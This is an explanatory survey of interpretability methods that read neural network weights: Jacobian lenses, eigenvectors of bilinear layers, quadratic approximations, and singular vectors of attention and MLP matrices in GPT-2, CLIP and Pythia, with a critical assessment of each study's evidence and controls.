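Gurnee and colleagues took a middle course in 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They studied the residual stream of Claude models, the running sum that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. For each layer they computed the derivatives of the final residual stream with respect to the residual stream at that layer. They averaged these over positions in the text, over all later positions and over 1,000 texts. The result is one matrix for each layer:

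J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), with t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, then applying the model's usual conversion to token scores, gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this the Jacobian lens. They average over texts because the Jacobian of a single text mixes the model's general tendency to express a concept with the particular use of that concept in that text. Unlike Golden, they use ordinary derivatives and do not try to reproduce the output exactly.

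The lens gives each token a direction in each layer. The researchers define the J-space as the set of activations that are non-negative combinations of a few of these directions, typically at most 25. The J-space is not a low-dimensional subspace, because the token directions outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream and may span all of it.

Their evidence also includes interventions. In one, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representations of concepts into a part inside the J-space, with a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, against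 5 per cent for the remainder at the same strength. Variance explained would therefore have been a poor guide here to which directions most affected the answer.

The lists of words were noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens. Averaging also brings back the problem of cancellation. If positive and negative inputs are equally common, the average slope of |x| is zero, the same as its expanded weight. Similarly, a direction that makes a word more likely in some texts and less likely in others could disappear from the averaged matrix, even if its effect on each text is strong.

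## Bilinear layers, whose weights can be decomposed without linearising

Expanded weights leave out a network's nonlinear steps, and a Jacobian describes them only at one input. Another option is to replace the network's ReLU with a nonlinearity simple enough that the weights still describe the layer exactly. Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that bilinear layers have this property. He and his co-authors developed the idea into a method, and *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) tested it on image classifiers and language models.

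### An exact quadratic form

A bilinear layer has two weight matrices of the same shape, W and V. It multiplies the input x by each of them, then multiplies the two results together entry by entry:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

A third matrix P usually turns g(x) into the layer's output. Llama's SwiGLU layers have the same form, except that one of the two results passes through the Swish function before the two are multiplied.

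If wₐ and vₐ are the rows of W and V that belong to hidden unit a, the unit's value is

(wₐ · x)(vₐ · x) = xᵀ(wₐvₐᵀ)x

This is a weighted sum of products xᵢxⱼ. Now choose an output direction u, and let cₐ be the amount that unit a contributes to it, which is an entry of Pᵀu. Adding up the units gives an output of xᵀQx, where

Q = ½ Σₐ cₐ(wₐvₐᵀ + vₐwₐᵀ)

Averaging each matrix with its transpose makes Q symmetric without changing the output, because xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ and only the sum of their coefficients matters.

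Every symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular unit vectors, called eigenvectors, that it only rescales. If Qeᵢ = λᵢeᵢ, the number λᵢ is the eigenvalue of eᵢ, and it may be positive or negative. In terms of the eigenvectors,

xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

No term mixes two eigenvectors, so a reader can consider them one at a time. The singular values of Q are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Keeping the k eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues therefore gives the best k-term approximation to Q.

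For example, a single hidden unit with w = (1,1) and v = (1,−1) computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂². The matrix wvᵀ has the rows (1,−1) and (1,−1), its transpose has the rows (1,1) and (−1,−1), and their average is Q = diag(1,−1). The eigenvectors of Q are the two axes, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. For x = (3,1), the weights give 4 × 2 = 8 and the eigenvectors give 9 − 1 = 8. Neither w nor v is an eigenvector, so someone looking at them separately would see a sum and a difference, and could easily miss that the first input raises the output and the second lowers it.

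Q is also unaffected by some arbitrary choices in the weights. Doubling w and halving v, or swapping w and v, changes both weight matrices but not Q or the layer's output. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that two bilinear layers with the same symmetric coefficients compute the same function, even if their W and V differ.

The eigenvectors themselves still depend on a condition that comes from the method. For example,

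x₁² − x₂² = (1.25x₁ + 0.75x₂)² − (0.75x₁ + 1.25x₂)²

is just as exact as the version with the two axes. The eigendecomposition returns the axes because it requires perpendicular directions, as SVD does.

### Pictures whose sign does not matter

Squaring removes the sign of e · x, so an input and its negative have the same effect. The eigenvalue alone determines whether that effect is positive or negative. This changes how one should read an eigenvector as a picture. In a picture of ordinary weights, one colour marks the pixels that excite a unit and the other marks those that inhibit it. In a picture of an eigenvector, a pattern that matches either colour produces a strong response, and a pattern that matches both produces a weak one:

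| Input | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | (x₁ − x₂)² |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 |

One eigenvector can therefore detect an edge whichever side is bright. In a bilinear layer, the simplified boundary detector, whose expanded weights cancelled to zero, would need only the eigenvector ½(1,−1,−1,1). But a reader cannot tell from the weights alone whether both versions of the pattern occur in real images.

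Eigenvectors also make the search for an optimised image unnecessary, because the input of length 1 that maximises xᵀQx is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Pearce and colleagues studied image classifiers that first multiply the pixels by an embedding matrix E, so they displayed an eigenvector e as the image Eᵀe. The entries of this image are the exact weights of the pixels x in e · (Ex).

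### Eigenvectors of image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues trained small networks with one bilinear layer on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. For each class, they set u to the direction that raises its score and decomposed the corresponding Q. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero. For the digit 5, the first two eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues detected the top horizontal stroke in different positions, and the next two detected the bottom part. Those with negative eigenvalues were harder to interpret, but generally matched strokes that a 5 should not have, such as an upward curve at the top right. On Fashion-MNIST, the leading eigenvectors detected edges in particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs.

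Keeping only a few eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. The leading eigenvectors of separately trained networks had a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on network size, where 1 means the same direction. No such evidence supported the singular vectors of VGG-16. The similarity between networks does not show that perpendicular directions are the natural parts of the computation, because the decomposition required perpendicular directions in every run.

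Training strongly affects how readable the pictures are. Without regularisation (measures against overfitting), the eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Adding random noise to the training images made them smoother and more like digits. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, hardly changed the leading eigenvectors but removed many of the small ones. Random shifts of the images only smeared the patches of overfitting, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, had little effect.

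The paper's main text says that noise also reduces the number of important eigenvectors, but an appendix reports that noise increases it and weight decay reduces it. The appendix measures this number as (Σ|λᵢ|)² / Σλᵢ², which equals 10 for ten equal eigenvalues. The measurement seems more reliable than the statement in the main text.

Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a puzzle with a known solution. A classifier had to answer "true" if an MNIST image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its photographic negative. Other researchers had already worked out this rule from an ordinary network, using several methods and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the task and decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" scores. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and its eigenvector showed the target picture. The task suits the method unusually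 well, because a squared projection treats a pattern and its negative alike. The network also needed biases to learn a threshold. Adding a constant input of 1 brings the resulting linear and constant terms into the quadratic form, so Q includes the biases too.

The researchers also used the eigenvectors to construct adversarial patterns, without running the network or doing any further training. Adding such a pattern to an image makes the network mistake the image for a chosen digit. Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so adding one directly could raise several scores. To avoid this, the researchers used the ten leading positive eigenvectors to compute patterns that each had a projection of 1 on one eigenvector and 0 on the others. A pattern for the digit 3 reduced accuracy much more than the same pixels in random order, even though it did not look like a 3. In a network trained without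 noise, they could make an effective pattern using only border pixels that are active in fewer than 1 per cent of images, which showed that the overfitting visible in the eigenvectors was a real weakness of the network.

### Language models

The output directions of an image classifier's last layer are its classes. A layer in the middle of a language model has no such labels, so Pearce and colleagues took its output directions from sparse autoencoders trained on the model's activations. Flattening the array of all the Q matrices and applying SVD also gives output directions, using the weights alone. In the MNIST network, the first SVD direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from digits with a horizontal one (mainly 5).

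Their main example is a feature in a six-layer transformer trained on short children's stories. The feature becomes active on words such as "not" and "never", and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. The largest terms in its Q multiply a feature for negation by a feature for negative sentiment, so both must be present. The eigenvalues show how squares can compute such a product. If a and b are the strengths of the two features,

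ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

which needs one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size. The real feature had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. When only one of the two input features is present, the two squares nearly cancel. When both are present, the positive term dominates.

Using only these two eigenvectors, the researchers could predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. They say they picked this example by hand. To see how typical it was, they examined many features in this model and in two larger ones, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56 per cent of the variance, so the approximation is useful but far from complete.

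The result also depends on the sparse autoencoder. In one comparison, training it sixteen times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The decomposition of Q uses only weights, but in these models the choice of u depends on data and on how long the autoencoder was trained.

### The cost of changing the layer

The method works only on networks with bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues compared the losses (prediction errors) of small transformers trained on the same stories. ReGLU is SwiGLU with a ReLU in place of Swish.

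| Training | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same amount of time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's loss with 6 per cent fewer passes, but each pass took longer. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained models of about 500 million parameters to the same loss and found practically no difference between bilinear and SwiGLU layers. Also replacing attention with a polynomial version raised the data needed by about 4 per cent. Riggs estimates that this kind of attention is between 15 per cent worse and 10 per cent better. Smaller models with these replacements performed much worse, perhaps because the training settings had been tuned for ordinary attention at that size.

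According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), deployed language models still use gated layers with a nonlinearity by default, so a model with bilinear layers has to be trained from scratch. Pearce and colleagues had found a possible shortcut, which relies on Swish becoming x/2 when β is 0, leaving a bilinear layer. They gradually lowered β to 0 in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and continued training for a total of 400 million tokens. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than in a copy trained for the same time without the change. However, the converted model is a different network, so its eigenvectors may not explain the original. Training a model so that most of its weights are zero also makes the weights easier to read by changing the network. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined such networks in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*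 (2026).

### Several bilinear layers

An exact description of one layer does not give an equally simple description of several. If a second layer squares the output of the earlier example, the result is

(x₁² − x₂²)² = x₁⁴ − 2x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴

Each layer doubles the highest possible degree, so L layers can give a polynomial of degree 2ᴸ. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, the coefficients of one layer form a 784 by 784 matrix for each output. With two layers, the array for each output has four axes and about 378 billion entries. Such an array generally can't be reproduced from a set of perpendicular eigenvectors.

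*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that simplifies the layers without building the full array. It first works upwards from the input, rewriting each layer so that its output directions are perpendicular and equally scaled, and moving whatever remains into the next layer. It then works downwards from the output, calculating how much each hidden direction contributes to the whole polynomial, given all the later weights, so that the least important directions can be removed.

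They tested it on a three-layer network for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Removing about 70 per cent of the hidden directions left accuracy unchanged at roughly 85 per cent. Applying SVD to each layer separately had missed this structure. By their measure, SVD gave 83 to 229 effective directions at different points in the network, and the new algorithm gave 2 to 13.

The network was also simpler than its degree suggests. In the first two layers, about 90 per cent of the weight, measured by its norm, multiplied a direction by the constant input, which is a linear operation. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they looked like digits. If the early layers had mostly multiplied different directions together, no single picture could have represented an eigenvector. The researchers expect deeper models to be harder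 to interpret. They also say their networks are as accurate as ordinary ones, but in their results the accuracy is 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points lower than that of ReLU networks with the same number of layers.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare deep networks without visualising them, by calculating a similarity between two networks from their weights, again layer by layer. It equals the similarity of the networks' outputs averaged over random inputs from a normal distribution. In one experiment, they trained an SVHN classifier to label any image with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. Their measure showed a clearer change than comparing the outputs on unmarked images or comparing the weights directly, and the change was largest for class 9. It detected the hidden behaviour without an example of the trigger, but did not identify the components responsible. The same calculation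 also worked on a two-layer language model with polynomial attention.

### Quadratic approximations of ordinary layers

One can also fit a quadratic function to an ordinary network. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the best polynomial approximation to a network with one hidden layer, assuming that its inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions. The quadratic approximation has a matrix Q for each output, which one can decompose as before. It also keeps some of the information that expanded weights lose. For example, when x follows a standard normal distribution, the best quadratic approximation to |x| is about 0.4 + 0.4x², which accounts for 88 per cent of the variance.

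For a ReLU network trained on MNIST, quadratic approximations explained more than 95 per cent of the variance in the outputs. The exact formula for a mixture required too much computation at this size, so the researchers started from a simpler formula and improved the fit by gradient descent. The leading eigenvector for the digit 3 grew to resemble a 3 during training, then became harder to read as the network began to overfit.

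They tested the simpler linear approximation by editing the images. An SVD of its coefficients gave ten input directions, as many as the network has outputs, and each direction was tied to a mixture of digit classes. Removing the first four from every image reduced the original ReLU network's accuracy to below 50 per cent. Removing all ten, out of 784 dimensions, reduced it to about chance, although people could still recognise the digits. The directions found from the approximation therefore mattered to the original network.

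Belrose and Rigg suggest applying the quadratic version to transformer layers and translating the resulting eigenvectors into words. The number of coefficients grows so quickly with the degree that degree 2 is the practical limit for layers of that size, so the method depends on a quadratic function fitting the layer well. Their evidence for a good fit comes from a network with one hidden layer, trained on a dataset that a mixture of normal distributions closely approximates.

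## Singular vectors of transformer weights

Belrose and Rigg suggested translating the eigenvectors of a transformer layer into words. One can also do this with the weights of an ordinary transformer, without approximation, because every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back to it. A direction that a matrix in layer 5 writes to has as many entries as a word embedding, so one can compare the two directly. The layers of InceptionV1 don't share a space in this way, so Voss and colleagues had to optimise an image for each direction.

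The residual stream also weakens the objection that a ReLU can break up an output direction spanning several units, because a transformer adds a layer's output to the stream without applying such a function to it. Later layers normalise the stream before using it, but this mostly changes the vector's length rather than its direction.

### Value-output and query-key matrices

An attention head moves information from one token to another. Let xᵢ be the residual stream at token i, a column of d numbers. The head's query, key and value matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, each map xᵢ to a shorter vector of d_h numbers. Its output matrix, W_O, maps a vector of d_h numbers back to d numbers. In GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, d is 768 and d_h is 64.

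The head first gives every pair of tokens a score:

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d_h = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ / √d_h, with M = W_QᵀW_K

A function called softmax turns the scores for token i into positive amounts aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The head then adds the following vector to the residual stream at token i:

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

The query-key matrix M therefore determines which tokens the head takes information from, and the value-output matrix W_O W_V determines what it does with that information. Both are d by d but have at most d_h non-zero singular values. No nonlinear step separates W_V from W_O, so their product represents their combined effect exactly, whereas the expanded weights of InceptionV1 are approximate.

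SVD decomposes an attention head's value-output matrix into a sum of terms σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ. For each term, the head reads along the right singular vector vᵣ at one token and writes along the left singular vector uᵣ at another, with strength σᵣ. In papers that represent activations as rows instead of columns, the head reads along the left singular vectors and writes along the right ones.

In the query-key matrix, both directions are for reading. Leaving out the constant √d_h, each term contributes

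σᵣ (uᵣ · xᵢ)(vᵣ · xⱼ)

to the score. As *SVD-Attention* (2026) notes, the left singular vectors form a basis for queries and the right ones a basis for keys, and the two are generally different. A term raises the score when both projections are positive, but also when both are negative. With σ = 2, projections of 3 and 1 contribute 6, and so do −3 and −1. One pair of vectors can therefore stand for two different matches between tokens, and a label for only one end of each vector misses the other match.

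### Words for the singular vectors of GPT-2

The words for a writing direction are the next tokens that the direction favours most. Golden later used the same readout for his Jacobians, but his directions change with the text, unlike the singular vectors of the weights.

Two researchers tried this on the GPT-2 family in 2022, mainly on GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers with 16 heads each. Many value-output matrices gave lists with an obvious theme. In head 10 of layer 22, one direction was about writing, others about recordings, newspapers and journals, and another about social media. The directions in head 3 of the same layer had no common theme, but each was distinct, with lists about cold, rain and animals. Some directions had opposite meanings at their two ends, such as fire and ice. Other heads gave mostly punctuation or nothing recognisable.

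They also applied SVD to the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. An MLP layer multiplies the residual stream by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Only one side of each matrix is in the residual stream, so only one vector of each singular pair can be translated into words. The lists from the MLP matrices mixed many more subjects than those from a single head, but they remained meaningful further down the ranking of singular values, to about the hundredth. The lists from the query-key matrices were much poorer. The researchers suspected that these matrices deal with grammar and position more than with meaning, which a list of words would not reveal.

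The researchers spent about six hours labelling 960 directions of the MLP input matrices by hand, 40 for each layer. They counted a direction as readable if roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its top tokens fitted one theme. The share of readable directions rose with depth, and within a layer it was highest in the middle of the ranking. They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of every MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2. GPT-3 gave a theme for about 40 to 50 per cent of the directions in early layers and 80 to 90 per cent in later ones. But its labels did not show the same pattern within a layer, which the researchers called a major inconsistency. GPT-3 also tended to give themes to meaningless lists, and a second prompt to check its answers only partly corrected this.

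The singular vector with the largest singular value was usually among the least informative, and corresponded to the most common tokens or the rarest. Brown reported a similar result for VGG-16, where the top direction tended to respond to fur or hair. In both cases, the matrix most strongly amplifies something that many inputs share.

As controls, the researchers looked at single MLP units, most of which gave no clear theme, and at matrices of random numbers, whose singular vectors gave none. The random matrices show that themes do not appear by chance, but not that the singular vectors are better than other directions in the space the head writes to. If a head's outputs all relate to places, many mixtures of its singular vectors would also give place names.

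A reader of the work pointed out that nearly equal singular values leave the singular vectors almost as arbitrary as equal ones do. For example, the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 0.99) has the two axes as its singular vectors, but changing the two zeros to 0.01 turns the singular vectors by 22.5 degrees. In the plot of one value-output matrix, many singular values were close together.

Other readers noted that SVD cannot return more directions than the rank of the matrix, so it must miss some features if the head handles more than 64 of them. They suggested sparse coding or NMF instead. Another reader asked how removing all the interpretable directions, or all the others, would affect the model, which would show how much of the computation the interpretable ones account for.

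The researchers removed single directions by subtracting σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ from the weights. In a text where "fire" was the expected next word, removing the "fire" direction from a head lowered that word's probability more than removing other directions did. Removing the "ice" direction raised the probability of "fire". These results support the labels, though removing one direction was rarely enough to change the model's overall behaviour.

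### Where the readout predicts what the model does

The vocabulary readout treats a direction as if it went straight to the final layer, but the layers in between can also respond to it. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) measured how much this matters in Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer language model from Google. They took directions from SVDs of column blocks of the weight matrices, added each one to the residual stream, and recorded how the scores of all tokens changed. They then compared the order of these changes with the order the readout predicted, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

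| Layers | MLP output matrix | Attention output matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 9 to 12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 18 to 24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 (the last) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

For the MLP matrices of early layers, the list of words is almost useless for predicting the effect on the output. The near-perfect agreement in the last layer is less impressive than it looks, because almost nothing after it can alter the direction. The table also suggests another explanation for the unreadable lists from GPT-2's early layers. The weights there may well have meaningful directions that affect words only after later layers process them.

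### Concepts for the heads of CLIP

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In CLIP, their singular vectors can be interpreted without optimised images. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder to give a photograph and its caption similar vectors, so a direction in the image encoder can be described in words even though that encoder never processes text.

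Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, used this to label value-output directions with a method called SITH. They worked mainly on the last four layers of OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, an open version of CLIP with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer. Each head has 64 singular pairs, so the four layers have 4,096 in total. The researchers focused on the writing directions because these affect the final image representation most directly.

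Before the SVD, the researchers adjust the weights for the scaling and centring that normalisation applies. They pass each writing direction through the encoder's final projection into the space that images and texts share. Images and texts occupy separate regions of this space, so they subtract the average image vector from the direction and the average text vector from each phrase. They describe the method as data-free. Labelling requires no activations from individual heads, but they did compute the average image vector from CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned images.

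The simplest label would be the phrases most similar to the direction. Gentile and colleagues give the example of a direction that stands for a red apple. If the list of phrases contains only "red" and "apple", picking the nearest one gives half of the meaning. They therefore approximate the direction v̂ by a sum of a few phrases,

v̂ ≈ c₁γ₁ + c₂γ₂ + … + c_Kγ_K, with every c ≥ 0

where each γ is the vector of a phrase from ConceptNet, a database with about 1.35 million entries. A standard greedy algorithm chooses the phrase most similar to v̂, finds the best coefficient, subtracts the result, and looks for the phrase most similar to the remainder r. It recalculates all the coefficients after each choice and stops after K phrases.

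The greedy algorithm tends to pick unrelated phrases, because anything that reduces the remainder will do. Gentile and colleagues changed the rule for choosing the next phrase to

score(γ) = r · γ + λ × (average of γ · γⱼ over the phrases already chosen)

Suppose the algorithm has chosen "scarlet" and has two candidates left. "Hiking" has a similarity of 0.30 to the remainder and 0.1 to "scarlet", while "crimson" has a similarity of 0.28 to the remainder and 0.5 to "scarlet". With λ = 0, the algorithm chooses "hiking". With λ = 0.3, "hiking" scores 0.33 and "crimson" scores 0.43, so the algorithm chooses "crimson".

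Many heads have a theme, as in GPT-2. In head 8 of layer 23, the five largest pairs all concern colours. The phrases for the first writing direction are "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and the next directions represent purple, blue and orange. Head 0 of that layer deals with materials and head 11 with letters, which CLIP apparently reads from watermarks. One direction in layer 20 combines "two girls", "doublepack", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which share only the number two. The researchers also found heads for colours, people and places in other sizes of CLIP.

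Some labels are less clear. For example, a reading direction summarised as yellowish has "ground zeroes" as its leading phrase. The non-negative coefficients also describe only one end of a direction, and the signs in an SVD are arbitrary, so another run could produce different phrases.

### Fidelity, coherence and the judge

Gentile and colleagues rated each label in two ways. Fidelity is the cosine similarity between the original direction and the one rebuilt from the phrases. For coherence, they asked GPT-5-mini, a language model, how well the phrases fit together on a scale from 1 to 5. They varied K from 5 to 50 and compared three ways of choosing phrases:

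| Choice of phrases | Coherence | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| The K most similar phrases | High | Poor, and hardly better with more phrases |
| Greedy algorithm (λ = 0) | Low | High |
| Greedy algorithm with the coherence term | Between the two, close to the first | Between the two, close to the second |

The coherence term rewards phrases that resemble one another, so a high coherence rating is partly a result of the algorithm and is not independent evidence that a direction has a single meaning. A polysemantic direction would need unrelated phrases to describe it, and these would score low on coherence. Fidelity reduces this problem somewhat, because a coherent label that leaves out half the direction should score badly on it.

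None of the methods reconstructed every singular vector, even with 50 phrases. Gentile and colleagues think that some vectors contain noise or information that no phrase expresses. When they replaced all the singular vectors in the last layer with the reconstructions, CLIP lost very little accuracy on four sets of photographs, so the parts that the phrases miss in this layer seem not to matter much for classification. Fidelity was lower in the three layers before it, perhaps because those layers represent simpler visual properties than ConceptNet describes, and perhaps because the final projection suits the last layer best. Fidelity was also slightly lower for the reading directions than for the writing directions.

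The researchers searched CC12M for the images whose representations at the same layer were most similar to each singular vector. A language model that accepts images then rated how well these images matched the vector's label. The ratings were high, particularly in the last layer, and were lower for TextSpan, an earlier method that labels whole heads from their activations on a set of photographs. These ratings test whether a label describes the images nearest to a singular vector, but not whether CLIP uses the vector as the label suggests.

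### Editing CLIP through its singular values

Changing a singular value and measuring the effect is a better test. The most convincing result comes from Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of birds against backgrounds from the wrong habitat. CLIP has to recognise the type of bird and often relies on the background. GPT-5-mini rated how strongly each of the 4,096 labels related to backgrounds or locations, again from 1 to 5, and the researchers set the singular values of those rated 3 or more to zero. The table gives the percentage accuracy on all pictures and on the group where the model did worst.

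| Model | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Same number of singular values removed at random | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads removed, chosen by TextSpan | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Singular values removed by their labels | 82.7 | 70.6 |

This result no longer depends on the judge's opinion of the labels, because accuracy on Waterbirds could have fallen. The random removals, averaged over five runs, show that damaging the model does not by itself help. But removing whole heads gives most of the same gain. Directions about places tend to lie in the same heads, while random removals would spread over all heads. A stricter control would remove as many directions from each head as the label-based removal did, but choose them without using the labels. This would separate the benefit of labelling individual vectors from the benefit of weakening the right heads.

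The other edits had much smaller effects. In one, the researchers tried to stop CLIP from retrieving violent or sexual content. They removed the directions that GPT-5-mini rated as strongly related to unsafe content, and set the singular values of moderately related ones to −1, which reverses their contribution. The test measures how often the matching safe item is among the first ten results:

| Query | Unchanged | Edited | Safe-CLIP |
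|---|---|---|---|
| Safe text | 75.1 | 74.5 | 69.2 |
| Safe image | 77.0 | 77.3 | 73.9 |
| Unsafe text | 29.3 | 29.5 | 46.3 |
| Unsafe image | 38.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

Safe-CLIP is a version of CLIP that other researchers trained for this purpose, starting from different weights. It does worse on safe queries but far better on unsafe ones. The edit barely changed the results for unsafe text, so either the labels did not identify the directions responsible, or CLIP also represents such content outside the last four layers.

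The researchers also strengthened directions whose phrases resembled the subject of a classification task and weakened the rest. Accuracy rose from 76.5 to 77.5 per cent on flowers, from 36.6 to 36.9 on aircraft and from 50.1 to 50.9 on textures. Scaling the directions randomly lowered accuracy slightly in all three cases. The gains are consistent, but an increase of at most one point is weak support for thousands of labels.

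Finally, they used SITH to examine fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. The singular vectors of the heads changed little when CLIP learned to classify flowers, pets or birds. They then applied SVD to the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning. For flowers, the phrases for the leading directions included "alpine flowers", and GPT-5-mini rated most of the directions as relevant to the new task on all three datasets. Reading weights has a clear advantage here because the difference matrix contains only what the training changed.

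### Pairs of directions in the query-key matrix

In a vision transformer, colouring each patch of a photograph by its projection onto uᵣ shows where the query feature appears, and colouring by the projection onto vᵣ shows where the matching key feature appears. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) treated singular vectors as pairs of interacting features and found interactions between the foreground and background of an image.

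The pairs also show whether a head attends to similar tokens. If uᵣ and vᵣ are nearly the same, the score is highest when both tokens contain the same feature. If they are very different, the head connects tokens with different content. Pan and colleagues found that in many vision transformers, especially those trained to classify images, early layers attend more to similar tokens, and late layers increasingly attend to dissimilar ones. Attention in vision transformers is commonly thought to group the patches of one object. The late-layer result suggests that it also supplies context from elsewhere in the image.

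*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) measures how strongly each pair of singular vectors is active on real images and separates interactions that depend on a patch's position from those that depend on its content. In a network trained with class labels, a few pairs with large singular values accounted for most of the activity.

A pair of singular vectors can be highly active without affecting attention, which matters when choosing which vectors to interpret. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score for a query does not change the attention weights. If one pair adds 100 to the score of every key and another adds 3 to the score of a single key, only the second pair affects where the head attends.

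### Do singular vectors coincide with features?

All of this work assumes that a singular vector lies along a feature that the model uses. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) tested this assumption in a small model where they could observe the features. The model represents each token as a sum of feature vectors, in a space with fewer dimensions than there are features, and has to recover the strength of every feature from the sum. They added an attention head and trained it to give a high score when the query contained one particular feature and the key contained another. Training adjusted the feature vectors and the head's weights together.

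With 20 features in 10 dimensions and one pair to detect, the head had only one large singular value. Its left singular vector lined up with the query feature and its right singular vector with the key feature. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs, all 40 features in the pairs lined up with singular vectors. These features had also become nearly perpendicular to the others, while the features outside the pairs remained in superposition.

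The perpendicular arrangement explains the alignment. Suppose the head should respond with strength T₁ to the pair (a₁, b₁), with strength T₂ to (a₂, b₂), and so on. If the a's are perpendicular unit vectors and the b's are too, the matrix

T₁a₁b₁ᵀ + T₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

does the job, and it is already an SVD with the strengths as singular values. If the features overlapped, SVD would return mixtures of them. Franco and colleagues proved that for a single pair, the alignment is exact when the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate when they overlap only a little.

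In the experiment with 20 pairs, the strengths decreased in equal steps from 26 to 7. Unequal strengths help SVD, because equal ones would give equal singular values and leave the individual pairs undetermined. The experiment was also simpler than a real model because no other head used the same features. In a real model, dozens of heads use the same residual stream, and a set of features that suits one head may not be perpendicular enough for another. When the researchers gave the head more pairs than it had dimensions, some features had to share singular vectors, but most singular vectors still lined up with a feature.

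No one knows the true features of a language model, so for real models Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, then only a few terms σᵣ(uᵣ · xᵢ)(vᵣ · xⱼ) should account for it. They subtracted the average score of the other tokens, since only differences affect softmax, and measured how evenly the remainder was spread over the terms:

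S = (average of |termᵣ|)² / (average of termᵣ²)

S is 1 if all n terms are equally large and 1/n if only one of them is not zero.

They applied this to Pythia-160M, a language model with published training checkpoints, on sentences such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", where the correct next word is "Jerry". Earlier work had identified the attention heads involved. S fell during training, as it did in the small model. When the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, S no longer fell. This is a much better control than a matrix of random numbers, because the rotated matrix has the same rank and singular values as the real one.

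They also counted how many terms it takes to reach the total, typically one to four in Pythia. This count can make the attention look simpler than it is, because some terms are negative. For example, if the terms are 5, 3 and −4, the total is 4. The first term alone exceeds it, so the count is one, even though the other two terms are nearly as large in magnitude.

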